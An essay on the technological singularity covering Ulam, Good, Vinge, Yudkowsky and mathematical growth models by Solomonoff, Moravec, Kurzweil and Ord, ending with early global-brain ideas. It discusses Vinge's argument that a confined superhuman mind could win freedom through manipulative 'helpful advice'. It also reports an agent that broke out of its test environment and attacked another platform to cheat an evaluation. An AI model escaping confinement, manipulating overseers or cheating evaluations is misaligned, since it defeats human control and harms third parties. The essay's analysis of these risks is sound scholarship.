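# The technological singularity: loss of control or wiser collective intelligence

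## What the singularity hypothesis claims: from Ulam in 1958 to Vinge in 1993

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which self-reinforcing growth in intelligence or technology makes the human future unpredictable or uncontrollable. The reasoning starts from a feedback loop in which human intelligence produces technology. If technology one day produces something more intelligent than people, that new intelligence can produce the next technology faster. Most writers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to play this role, and they call the process of AI improving AI, with or without human help, recursive self-improvement. They expect it to lead eventually to superintelligence, an intellect, single or collective, that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive work.

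People have long disagreed about whether that intellect would be single or collective. Some expect a machine that surpasses its makers and escapes their control, while others expect intelligence to grow across networks of people and machines, and hope the result will be wiser than either alone.

For decades, mostly science fiction writers and a few mathematicians discussed the singularity. By 2026, it was appearing in letters to investors. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that the founders of the payments company Stripe told their investors in August that the world had entered the singularity on January 1. They conceded that the term, which has been vague from the start, was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked".

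### A conversation with von Neumann

The mathematician John von Neumann died in February 1957. A year later his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation with him about the acceleration of technology and the changes it brings to people's lives. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs "as we know them, could not continue".

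That is Ulam's whole account. He gave no date, used no quotation marks and left it unclear which of the two men chose the word "singularity". He also did not mention thinking machines. Just before this passage, he described von Neumann's worry that civilization might come to value abstract science less.

In mathematics, however close one looks to an essential singularity, a function takes every complex value with at most one exception, so its values nearby don't suggest a value for the point itself. On the next page Ulam likens von Neumann's way of forecasting politics to "analytic continuation", which means extending a function beyond the region where it is known. A function can't be extended to an essential singularity this way. The parallel may be accidental, but it is close to what later writers meant by a singularity, a point where extrapolation stops working.

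Von Neumann himself had made a more down-to-earth argument in *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955). He observed that faster technology had done little to shorten the time things take, because human reaction times and habits fix most time scales. Instead, it let people act over larger territories in the same time, and by the 1950s they could act over the whole planet. Because there was no territory left to expand into, he expected further acceleration to cause instability. The actors in his account are all people and states. Later writers dropped the assumption that human reaction times set the pace.

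### Good's ultraintelligent machine

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes a 1951 text in which Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. The statistician I. J. Good later proposed a mechanism by which machines could surpass people.

Good (1962) gave his first full sketch of the idea, in a casual tone, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the expense, people could then probably build the equivalent of a human baby, and for a small further percentage, a baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected an "explosive development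 in science" to follow, meaning far faster scientific progress than ever before. He guessed the date would be 1978.

The version that people still quote is from three years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasons as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
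2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

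The term "intelligence explosion" still means rapid growth in machine capability that occurs because each system helps to build a better successor. Good also forecast that a machine capable of starting one would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century.

The first three steps are hard to fault. If people could build the machine, a better designer than people could presumably build something at least slightly better. Step 4 needs further assumptions, because the premises do not establish how large each improvement is or whether each is harder to find than the last. If improvements shrink quickly enough, the series levels off. Good knew that there might be a ceiling. In 1962 he thought it "odds on" that machines had none, and suggested that if they did, specially bred human geniuses might find a way through it. An editor of the volume also cautioned that some problems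 might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them.

Some quotations of the passage leave out the condition in step 5, which changes the passage's meaning. Good was enthusiastic about ultraintelligent machines and opened the 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. But he expected the benefit only if the machine was docile enough to explain how people can control it. This condition is odd because people would have to trust the explanation before they had control. Good gave no reason to expect docility and no method for producing it.

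He also anticipated, half in jest, that the number of machines might not matter. Machines that communicate closely enough could act as one, so whether there is one machine or several becomes "a matter of definition". He wanted a single machine under the United Nations, and imagined an American and a Russian machine meeting at a summit and deciding to merge. People have no part in this network. He remarked that human committees have to rely on speech, which is slow.

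### Vinge's four routes

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, gave the idea its name. He first used the word in print in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, in a passage that an online dictionary of science fiction quotes under *Singularity*. He wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history reaches a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole, and a novelist can no longer extrapolate realistically beyond it.

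Ten years later, Vinge (1993) turned this into an argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four ways it could come about. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users could reasonably be called superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain itself. The first three depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates mainly on the steady growth of computing power.

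Vinge explained why any of these would end an era by comparing humans with other animals. Animals often adapt to new problems no faster than natural selection allows, because their adaptations have to be tested in the real world. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A greater intelligence would speed up that inner simulation again and use it, among other things, to create still greater intelligence on a still shorter time scale. Vinge accepted Good's argument about the runaway but thought Good was too comfortable about the outcome, because such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

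Vinge accepted that the singularity might never happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers then believed, the hardware of 1993 could fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. In that case, he expected hardware performance to level off early in the new century, because nobody would manage to automate the complex design work needed to improve it further. But he thought that if the singularity was possible, it was unavoidable, because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, and a country that forbids such advances only ensures that someone else makes them first.

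Eric Drexler, known for his writing on nanotechnology, had proposed to keep such minds under rules or physical confinement and to use their results safely. Vinge considered this impractical. Against confinement, he asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, a machine would do a year's thinking in about half a minute of our time. Over some years of their own time, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. Vinge also believed that any built-in rules strict enough to be safe would leave the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted rival, and that competition would then favour the dangerous model.

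Neither half of this argument proves that confinement is impossible. Someone could lock up a mind and never take its advice, or accept a weaker machine. Vinge's case depends on people wanting to use what they have built, and on rivals wanting the same. He also pointed out that speed is the milder form of superhumanity. A dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years might never reach a single human insight, and he thought a mind as far beyond humans as humans are beyond dogs would be much stranger than one that was only faster.

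The second half of the essay is about what Vinge called intelligence amplification, which means using networks and interfaces to improve what people can do. He thought this was very likely "a much easier road" than building a separate mind, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems of development in humans. He suggested that chess tournaments could admit teams of a human and a program, that decision software could take guidance from its user as well as give it, and that local networks could turn a working group into a "combination organism" that does better than its members. He thought the Internet was progressing fastest and might bring on the singularity before anything else did.

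Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would also prove clearly safer, but admitted he could not show it. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite". Humans carry an evolutionary history of deadly competition, and a mind built from nothing might turn out more benign than an enhanced person. Even an Internet that woke up with all of humanity inside it could look like a nightmare. In the end, he claimed only that amplification deserved attention and might give people more options.

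Both later traditions can start from these pages. Writers who fear a runaway machine develop the first route and the failure of confinement, while those who look to networks develop the second route and the pages on amplification. However, the idea of a global brain, which treats the network of people and information technology as one problem-solving system, predates Vinge. Gizmodo reports that he later divided the network route into two versions, one in which the superhuman being consists of humanity with its computers and databases, and one in which it consists of a network of embedded microprocessors.

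### Three claims under one word

The word "singularity" had come to cover so many ideas that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, tried to separate them in a 2007 blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit he helped found. He identified three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
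| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide | Change follows smooth curves, so one can date future inventions fairly precisely | Ray Kurzweil |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will differ in kind | Only an equally intelligent mind could predict a superhuman one, so the future is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
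| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | The loop surges up to superintelligence before physical limits stop it | Good, Yudkowsky |

The core claims support one another, in Yudkowsky's view, while the strong claims tend to conflict. Anyone who extends today's trend in computing to the year 2099 is predicting what happens after the horizon, and is also assuming that smarter designers would leave the trend as it was. (He credited Vinge with coining the word, which overlooks Ulam.)

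Each of the three core claims could be true without the other two. Von Neumann estimated that the capacity of computing machines had nearly doubled every year from 1945, a thousandfold in a decade. People designed all of those machines, so change accelerated without a superior mind or a loop of self-improvement. Similarly, if someone built a mind far beyond the human level after a century of slow progress, its actions could be impossible to predict even if it never improved itself or anything else.

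An intelligence explosion could follow decades of stagnation, and it need not make everything after it unpredictable. For example, a weak chess player cannot predict a champion program's moves but can predict who will win. An explosion does require a chain reaction, and Yudkowsky puts the threshold at one, meaning that each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If that average, k, is below 1, a single improvement leads to a total of 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) improvements, including itself. At k = 0.9, the chain dies out after ten improvements. If k is above 1, the sum has no limit, and only physical limits or a fall in k can end the growth. Models of growth in continuous time have a similar threshold.

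People who announced or denied the singularity in 2026 often meant different things by the word, so they could all be right about the facts and still disagree about whether it had arrived. *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) prints a speech in which Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun. He quoted Vinge, but the consequence he stressed was that science as a whole would speed up, which is accelerating change. In July, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now, like, in the singularity". *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (ABC News, 2026) explained the milestone as technology that can improve itself, which is Good's loop. According to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Altman himself describes a gradual change during which people stay in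 control and daily life still seems normal, which bears little resemblance to Vinge's singularity. Brian Jackson, a research director interviewed for the same article, said the singularity had not come, because AI was not yet setting its own goals or sustaining itself. Neither test appears in Yudkowsky's list.

### Control, alignment and wisdom

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or redirect AI systems or the processes that depend on them. Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its designers or society intend. Good's word "docile" does not distinguish between the two. A badly aligned system may still be easy to switch off, and a well aligned one may be impossible to stop, which would be tolerable only while it stayed aligned. Jackson gives an example of the first case. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its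 test environment and attacked another company's platform to cheat on an evaluation. Its makers had not intended this, but they could still shut it down.

Collective intelligence is the ability of people, machines or both to solve problems as a group. Vinge thought he could already see it in 1993. He believed that system administrators could not have kept the computers of the day running without the "group mind" of Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups.

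A machine or group can be capable, meaning good at solving problems, and still pursue foolish ends. Wisdom is good judgement about which ends to pursue and about what one does not know. Von Neumann, for example, expected that within a few decades people would be able to alter the climate on any scale they liked, and could make a new ice age to annoy others, but he held that their ability to do so was "no index to what should be done". He had no general remedy, and he rejected a ban on dangerous technology as unworkable, for much the same competitive reasons that Vinge gave later. He saw safety only in a long series of small, correct decisions, and he asked for patience, flexibility and intelligence.

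Those who hope for a wiser collective therefore need to show that networks of people and machines can be wise, not just clever. Vinge did not try to. He meant his group software for teams working on a task, and he warned that in a political setting it "would simply enforce the power of the persons making the rules".

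## Models of accelerating growth, from Solomonoff in 1985 to Ord in 2026

In Yudkowsky's chain reaction, growth dies out or runs away depending on whether each improvement triggers, on average, more than one other. When growth is continuous, the threshold lies in an exponent. The usual equation is

dA/dt = kA^p

where A is capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it grows, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The growth exponent, p, describes the feedback, meaning how much faster a more capable system improves. At p = 0 there is no feedback, and capability rises by the same amount every year. At p = 1/2, a system four times as capable improves only twice as fast. At p = 1, speed is proportional to capability, so growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date.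 This is a finite-time singularity.

For p = 2 the date takes only a few steps to find. Let A₀ be capability at time zero.

1. Rearrange dA/dt = kA² as dA/A² = k dt.
2. Integrate both sides from time zero to time t, which gives 1/A₀ − 1/A = kt.
3. Solve for A, which gives A = A₀/(1 − kA₀t).

The denominator reaches zero at t* = 1/(kA₀), where A becomes infinite. With A₀ = 1 and k = 0.1 per year, t* is 10 years. Capability reaches 2 after 5 years, 4 after 7.5 and 8 after 8.75, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. The same derivation gives t* = 1/[(p − 1)kA₀^(p−1)] for any p above 1.

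Any exponent p above 1 produces a singularity. The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised that merely setting it to 2 did so. In a short note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) then wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n and found that A reaches infinity at time n. The singularity comes later as p falls towards 1, but disappears only when p equals 1. The table shows some cases with k and A₀ both set to 1.

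| p | Capability at time t | Capability at t = 0.9 | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + t | 1.90 | never |
| 1/2 | (1 + t/2)² | 2.10 | never |
| 1 | e^t | 2.46 | never |
| 1.01 | (100/(100 − t))^100 | 2.47 | at t = 100 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 10 | at t = 1 |

The third and fourth curves have completely different futures, and at t = 0.9 they differ by less than half a percent.

A well-known early example of such a curve comes from *Doomsday* (1960), in which von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of the p = 2 kind to world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. According to *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution*, it matched the population record from the year 1 to 1958 extremely well. But population growth began to slow within about a decade of the paper, so a good fit to nearly two thousand years of data did not make the curve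 reliable for the next seventy.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff, who helped to create the mathematical theory of inductive inference, applied this kind of equation to AI. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from the observation that the cost of computing halved about every four years. He assumed that computer scientists were responsible for this, and that progress would speed up in proportion to their number. Once artificial computer scientists were as numerous as the human ones, the halving time would itself halve. His model has two equations:

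dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community counted as 1. R is yearly spending on artificial researchers, x is computing power per dollar, and a is (ln 2)/4, which reproduces the four-year halving when c stays at 1. Together the equations give dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R. Once c is large, the c² term dominates, so growth again has p = 2.

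In Solomonoff's model, any positive spending therefore leads to infinity. If a year's budget buys, at the starting price, machines equal to the whole human community, the model reaches infinity in about 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5 years, which is less than five times as long as with the full budget.

Solomonoff also estimated the costs, guessing that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would have cost 100 billion dollars that year, but would cost only 100 million after forty more years of falling prices. With spending of ten million dollars a year, the "infinity point" would follow about 11 years later. He did not believe growth would actually become infinite, because infinities in science usually mean that the equations are breaking down. He instead expected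 growth of at least a hundredfold over those 11 years. Even this depended on computing costs continuing to fall, which had so far required one radically new technology after another, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He admitted that for technologies nobody had yet discovered, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

A simpler version of his model comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, imagines that AI does all the work of making computers faster, and that the AI researchers run on those computers. Each doubling of speed then halves the time to the next one. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third half a year, and so on:

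2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

If speed first doubles in two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Suppose instead that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips. The first four doublings still take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, so the two models are identical for the first 45 months. The fifth takes three months instead of six weeks and ends at year 4. By then speed has reached infinity in the first model and risen 32-fold in the second. After that, the second model's speed rises 16-fold a year, which is very fast but is ordinary exponential growth.

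### How quickly the steps must shrink

A singularity doesn't require each step to take half as long as the last. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) began with the generous assumption that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If a fixed number of people do the research, computer speed grows at a steady exponential rate, as in Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If computers do the research at a rate proportional to their own speed, that speed reaches infinity in a finite time.

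Moravec thought the assumption too optimistic, because much new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect. He weakened the assumption to see when the singularity would disappear, and found that it persisted under weaker assumptions than he had expected. If computer speed rises only in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential, but if speed rises with the square of knowledge, the model still produces a singularity.

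The threshold is easier to see in steps. Suppose that designing a new generation of machines takes two years at the original speed. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, the steps take 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 years and so on. A hundred generations take about ten years and a million take about 29, and the total keeps growing without limit. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, infinitely many generations take only about 3.3 years in total.

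Between these cases lies a narrow band of curves that outrun every exponential without reaching infinity. The simplest comes from

dA/dt = kA log A

whose solution is a double exponential, in which the logarithm of A itself grows exponentially. Moravec found that squaring the logarithm is enough to bring the singularity back. He also found that multiplying by further logarithms of logarithms gives triple and quadruple exponentials, still with no infinity.

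Ord explains how this formula could arise from the way researchers work together. Let A be the number of AI researchers. If each contributes a fixed amount to the growth of A, whatever the others do, growth is exponential. If each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A, because they learn a little from one another, A grows at a rate proportional to A log A. If each contributed in proportion to A, the growth rate would be proportional to A², which would lead to a singularity. In an afterthought to his essay, Solomonoff expected large benefits from working together. Human scientists have to communicate through narrow verbal channels, while the parts of one large machine could exchange everything in detail, so he thought a machine n times as large would do much more than n times the science.

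### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is probably the best-known forecaster of the singularity, and his curve never reaches infinity. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 "famous" calculators and computers of the twentieth century. His points curved upwards on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth would be a straight line. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

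Kurzweil's explanation has two feedback loops. In the first, engineers use the products of one stage of technology to build the next. In his equations, this loop alone gives only an ordinary exponential if computer power is proportional to knowledge. In the second loop, people spend more on a technology as it becomes more useful. If that spending also grows exponentially, the result is a double exponential. The formula he printed for this result simplifies to an exponential of t², which grows more slowly, but his equations do give a double exponential, as does the formula he fitted to the data. The extra acceleration in this model comes from growing budgets, so if people stopped increasing them, growth would fall back to an ordinary exponential.

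The equation dA/dt = kA log A also produces a double exponential. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, which Ord cites, Kurzweil said he found this form more plausible than a power of A above 1. He did not see how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". He sees the singularity as the nearly vertical part of a curve whose growth rate stays finite, and thinks it looks like a rupture only to people of present-day intelligence.

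Kurzweil has not changed his two main dates, 2029 for AI at the human level and 2045 for the singularity. MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025) covers a lecture that year in which he said that by 2045 people will have fully merged with AI and their intelligence will expand a millionfold (about twenty doublings), "what we call the singularity". TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes a 2026 podcast interview in which he said "I still predict 2029" for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking. He thought that 2026 would bring many things that resemble it but that people would not yet be convinced.

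Critics of the curves object first to the choice of data. Kurzweil picked the machines himself, and he picked a technology that had improved for a century. A plot of aircraft speed would show decades of rapid progress and then very little, since the record for a crewed jet dates from 1976 and airlines have since retired Concorde. Even for computers, the curve depends on which machines are included. In one updated version, the seven newest points are all Nvidia graphics processors, which do many simple calculations in parallel and so are a different kind of machine from the earlier ones. Kurzweil answers that speed per dollar is the right measure because it captures every kind of cleverness, including new designs. That is a reasonable defence of the computing chart, but it does not support his broader claim that the law covers all technology.

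Another criticism is that exponential growth never lasts. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann complained that the singularity is just exponential growth taken to its logical conclusion. The physicist Theodore Modis argues that real growth processes follow S-curves, which look exponential at first and then flatten. At the "knee", where Kurzweil expects growth to take off, an S-curve has only about a hundredfold growth left. Kurzweil agrees that each individual technology follows an S-curve. But he thinks that a new technology takes over each time an old one runs out, as had already happened four times in computing, and that the chain of S-curves forms a continuing exponential. He expects the physical limits of matter and energy to constrain growth only after this century. The four successions are encouraging, but they are a small sample, and the law doesn't guarantee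 that a fifth technology will be ready on time.

In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) reissued a 2005 review in which he called Moore's law the key to Kurzweil's whole argument and joked that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is always twenty years away. The joke doesn't fit Kurzweil, whose predicted date was forty years away in 2005 and is now nineteen years away. Kurzweil also predicted in 2001 that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits would take over, so its end doesn't refute him.

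His own later description of the data is more damaging. In a 2024 interview with the radio programme Science Friday, he called his chart "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph" and said that progress had made the same shift every year for 81 years. A straight line means a constant doubling time, so this description supports steady exponential growth and contradicts the upward curve of 2001, which was his evidence for a double exponential. By the formula he fitted in 2001, computing power per dollar should now double about every ten and a half months, and the doubling time should still be falling.

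The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, objects to Kurzweil's reasoning but mistakes his curve for a steeper one. Bess follows Kurzweil's intervals as they shrink from fourteen years to seven "and so on", and finds that the reasoning soon becomes absurd. If each interval were half the last, progress would indeed become infinite after 28 years. But if the rate of progress doubles every decade, as Kurzweil claimed, and one batch of progress takes 14 years, the next equal batches take about 7, 4.7 and 3.5 years. These are 14 divided by 2, 3 and 4, the same pattern as Moravec's linear speed-up, and their sum has no limit.

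### Ord's condition on generation time

Economists who model AI research usually go back to dA/dt = kA^p, with A as the efficiency of AI software. The artificial workforce is then A multiplied by the available compute (the chips and processing time for AI). The speed of research depends on the size of this workforce raised to a power λ, which accounts for researchers who work at the same time duplicating or obstructing one another's work. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and β measures how quickly this happens. If AI does all the research and compute stays fixed, p = 1 + λ − β, so p exceeds 1 when λ/β does. Economists call this ratio the returns to research, r, and try to estimate it from past data.

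Ord objects that all such equations treat feedback as instantaneous. An AI system has to write code, run experiments or train a successor before an improvement can feed back into the next round. He calls the time each round takes the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

To see what difference this makes, take growth with p = 2, k = 1 and A₀ = 1. The continuous curve reaches infinity at time 1. Now apply the same rule in steps, so that each system adds the square of its own capability to produce the next:

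1, 2, 6, 42, 1806, …

The next number is over three million, and after that the number of digits roughly doubles at each step. But if every step takes one unit of time, capability is only 2 at the date when the smooth curve is infinite, and it stays finite at every later date. This is because only finitely many steps happen before any given time, and each adds a finite amount. The same is true with a faster rule, or if the steps get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

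Infinity therefore requires infinitely many trips around the loop in a finite time. Ord's theorem gives the exact conditions. Let T₁, T₂, T₃, … be the successive generation times, and let ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃, … be the gains in capability. Capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

- the sum of the generation times converges, meaning that it stays below some fixed limit however many terms one adds, and
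- the sum of the gains diverges to infinity.

Ord calls the first condition the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps. The proof is that if the first condition fails, only finitely many steps fit before any date, and if the second fails, capability never passes a certain level. If both hold, infinitely many steps finish by a fixed date, and capability passes every level by then.

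A singularity requires both conditions. Suppose that generation times shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and that each trip multiplies A by 2 to the power A. A soon becomes enormous, but there is no singularity, because the times add up without limit. If instead the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n to capability, there is a singularity, because the times add up to about 101 years while the gains add up without limit. So a singularity depends mostly on how quickly the loop shortens, and hardly at all on how much each trip achieves.

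The more commonly quoted doubling time can't replace the generation time here. If capability follows the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, 1806, with one step a year, it multiplies by 2, then 3, 7 and 43. The doubling time falls from 12 months to 7.6, 4.3 and then 2.2, and continues towards zero. No singularity is coming, because each generation still takes a year, but the doubling times alone would suggest one.

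Ord notes that a continuous equation behaves the same way as one with discrete time steps if present growth depends on capability a fixed time ago. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) proved this for their own models of AI research in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. Any fixed delay, however short, prevents capability from becoming infinite in finite time and leaves double exponential growth. Such growth is the normal result of strong feedback with a fixed delay, whereas Moravec's smooth equations needed a very special formula to produce it.

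### Phases and limits

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, and designing a better way to train a model takes months. An AI system can take just seconds to rewrite the scaffold, the software around a model that organises its work. But rewriting the scaffold improves only a small part of the whole, and he expects the gains to run out if the model inside stays the same.

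If the generation time does hit a floor while each trip still multiplies capability by a constant factor, an explosion would go through several phases:

1. People do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls towards machine speed. The growth rate itself rises, so capability grows faster than any exponential.
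3. The generation time reaches its floor, and capability grows exponentially again, much faster than before.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Only the second phase resembles the runaway curves, and it ends when the loop can't get any shorter. Ord considers this course plausible but doesn't claim to have shown that it will happen. The phases look different under other assumptions. For instance, if each trip around the loop adds a fixed amount, the fast phase becomes a straight line.

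The ceiling could lie in several places. A perfect reasoner would still have to run experiments, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. Our solar system has only one star's worth of energy. Silicon chips may level off far below what physics allows, and neural networks far below the best possible software. Training data may lack whole areas of knowledge, especially what people don't put into words. Or the first system may have flaws that stop the process early. Different explosions could therefore stop at different levels, some well below the perfect mind that people often assume when they reason about the aftermath.

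### What the measure can hide

These models all assume that intelligence can be represented by a number, A, but nobody agrees on how to measure it. Even if people agreed on a ranking of systems, they would still have to decide how far apart the ranks are. In Ord's example, chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the usual Elo scale. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the odds of beating an opponent of fixed strength, and those odds have risen exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, so whether chess programs improve linearly or exponentially depends on the scale used.

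Whether growth is faster than exponential can therefore depend on the scale, but whether it reaches infinity depends on the scale less. If a quantity goes to infinity by some date, so does its logarithm. With some pairs of measures, however, one can go to infinity while the other stops at a limit. A system that fails at one task in ten completes about ten tasks per failure, and one that fails at one in a thousand completes about a thousand. If the system stops failing, the number of tasks per failure is infinite, while the success rate has only risen from 90% to 100%. Ord compares this with what physicists call a coordinate singularity, such as the one that early calculations placed at the edge of a black hole, which turned out to be an effect of the chosen coordinates.

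He thinks this warning applies to one of the most widely used measures of AI progress, the time horizon from the research group METR. It measures a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. The time horizon has grown exponentially or even faster. A model with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of task in the test with perfect reliability, but it might still learn far less efficiently than a person or lack creativity, because the test does not cover those. Another system could also be much better at harder tasks of the same kind.

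It is also hard to tell from data which curve growth is following. Suppose a good measure of capability grows by 10%, 20% and then 30% in successive months. Under dA/dt = kA^p, p would have to be above 1, which implies a singularity. But if the growth rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, capability grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date. Measurements from a limited period can't settle whether a singularity will come, because that depends on the whole future course of the curve. Ord still counts signs of p above 1 as weak evidence for an explosion. He suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for training new models.

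Li and colleagues calculate how late a warning could come even for an ideal observer. In their model, improvements arrive at random moments, and more often as capability rises. The observer sees every improvement, knows the starting rate, and only has to decide whether the pace is constant or accelerating. If each improvement adds 10% to capability and p is 1.39, a value they use for illustration, their formula implies that the observer needs about 29 improvements to decide with a 5% risk of error. By then capability has grown about sixteenfold, and on average two-thirds of the time before the explosion has passed. Real observers see much less, such as product releases and papers of uncertain value.

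Random timing also makes the date of the explosion uncertain, and the range of likely dates shrinks only in proportion to the expected time remaining. If each improvement raises capability by 10%, the typical error is about 14% of that time, whether it is ten years or ten days. If each improvement doubles capability, the error is about 37%. Li and colleagues stress that these are properties of a model, not forecasts for AI.

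### Fast growth without infinity

The mathematics gives good reason to doubt that growth could become infinite, and hardly anyone in this debate expected it to. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that his equations had failed, Kurzweil chose a curve without one, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes in one. They claim that capability could rise by a very large factor before some limit stops it, so an argument that growth cannot be infinite does little to weaken their forecasts.

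Kurzweil's curve never becomes infinite, but he still wrote that progress will "literally get out of our control" and that people will lose the illusion of having a hand on the plug. To illustrate what he expected from a scientific community a hundred times larger, Solomonoff asked readers to imagine relativity, aircraft, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all arriving in a single year. In Ord's example, AI makes research ten times as fast and changes nothing else, so the curve keeps its shape but each year brings a decade of progress. Ord warns that AI capabilities could then advance faster than safety research, and faster than companies and societies can think about what they are doing.

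The three-month floor on doubling time in Solomonoff's example removes the singularity but still leaves people little time. If a parliament needs two years to pass a law, the systems it set out to regulate will double in capability eight times in that period, becoming 256 times as capable.

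## The global brain: a distributed singularity, 1938 to 2015

Solomonoff, Moravec and Ord all describe a loop that could run entirely inside machines. Writers who favour the second of Vinge's four routes, through networks, hope that a global brain will look after people because people are part of it. Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, has developed this idea in the most detail. His account of how a network could become more capable is much stronger than his account of why it would be benevolent.

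### From the world brain to the global brain

*Conceptions of a Global Brain* (Heylighen, 2011), a historical review, shows that the idea is older than the Internet. In 1938 the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain", a permanent world encyclopaedia that a large staff of indexers would keep up to date and anyone could consult. Wells expected it to give humanity a common purpose, "dissolving human conflict into unity". The world brain would store knowledge but not solve problems, and Wells gave little reason to think that people who know the same facts will want the same things.

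The palaeontologist and Jesuit priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin held that consciousness increases with complexity. He thought that evolution, having produced living things, was now producing a noosphere, a worldwide layer of thought and communication. In a 1947 essay, he wrote that it was becoming less possible every day "to act or think otherwise than collectively". Vidal (2021) comments on the essay passage by passage in *Teilhard's Formation of the Noosphere*. The Vatican suppressed Teilhard's views, and his major works appeared only after his death in 1955.

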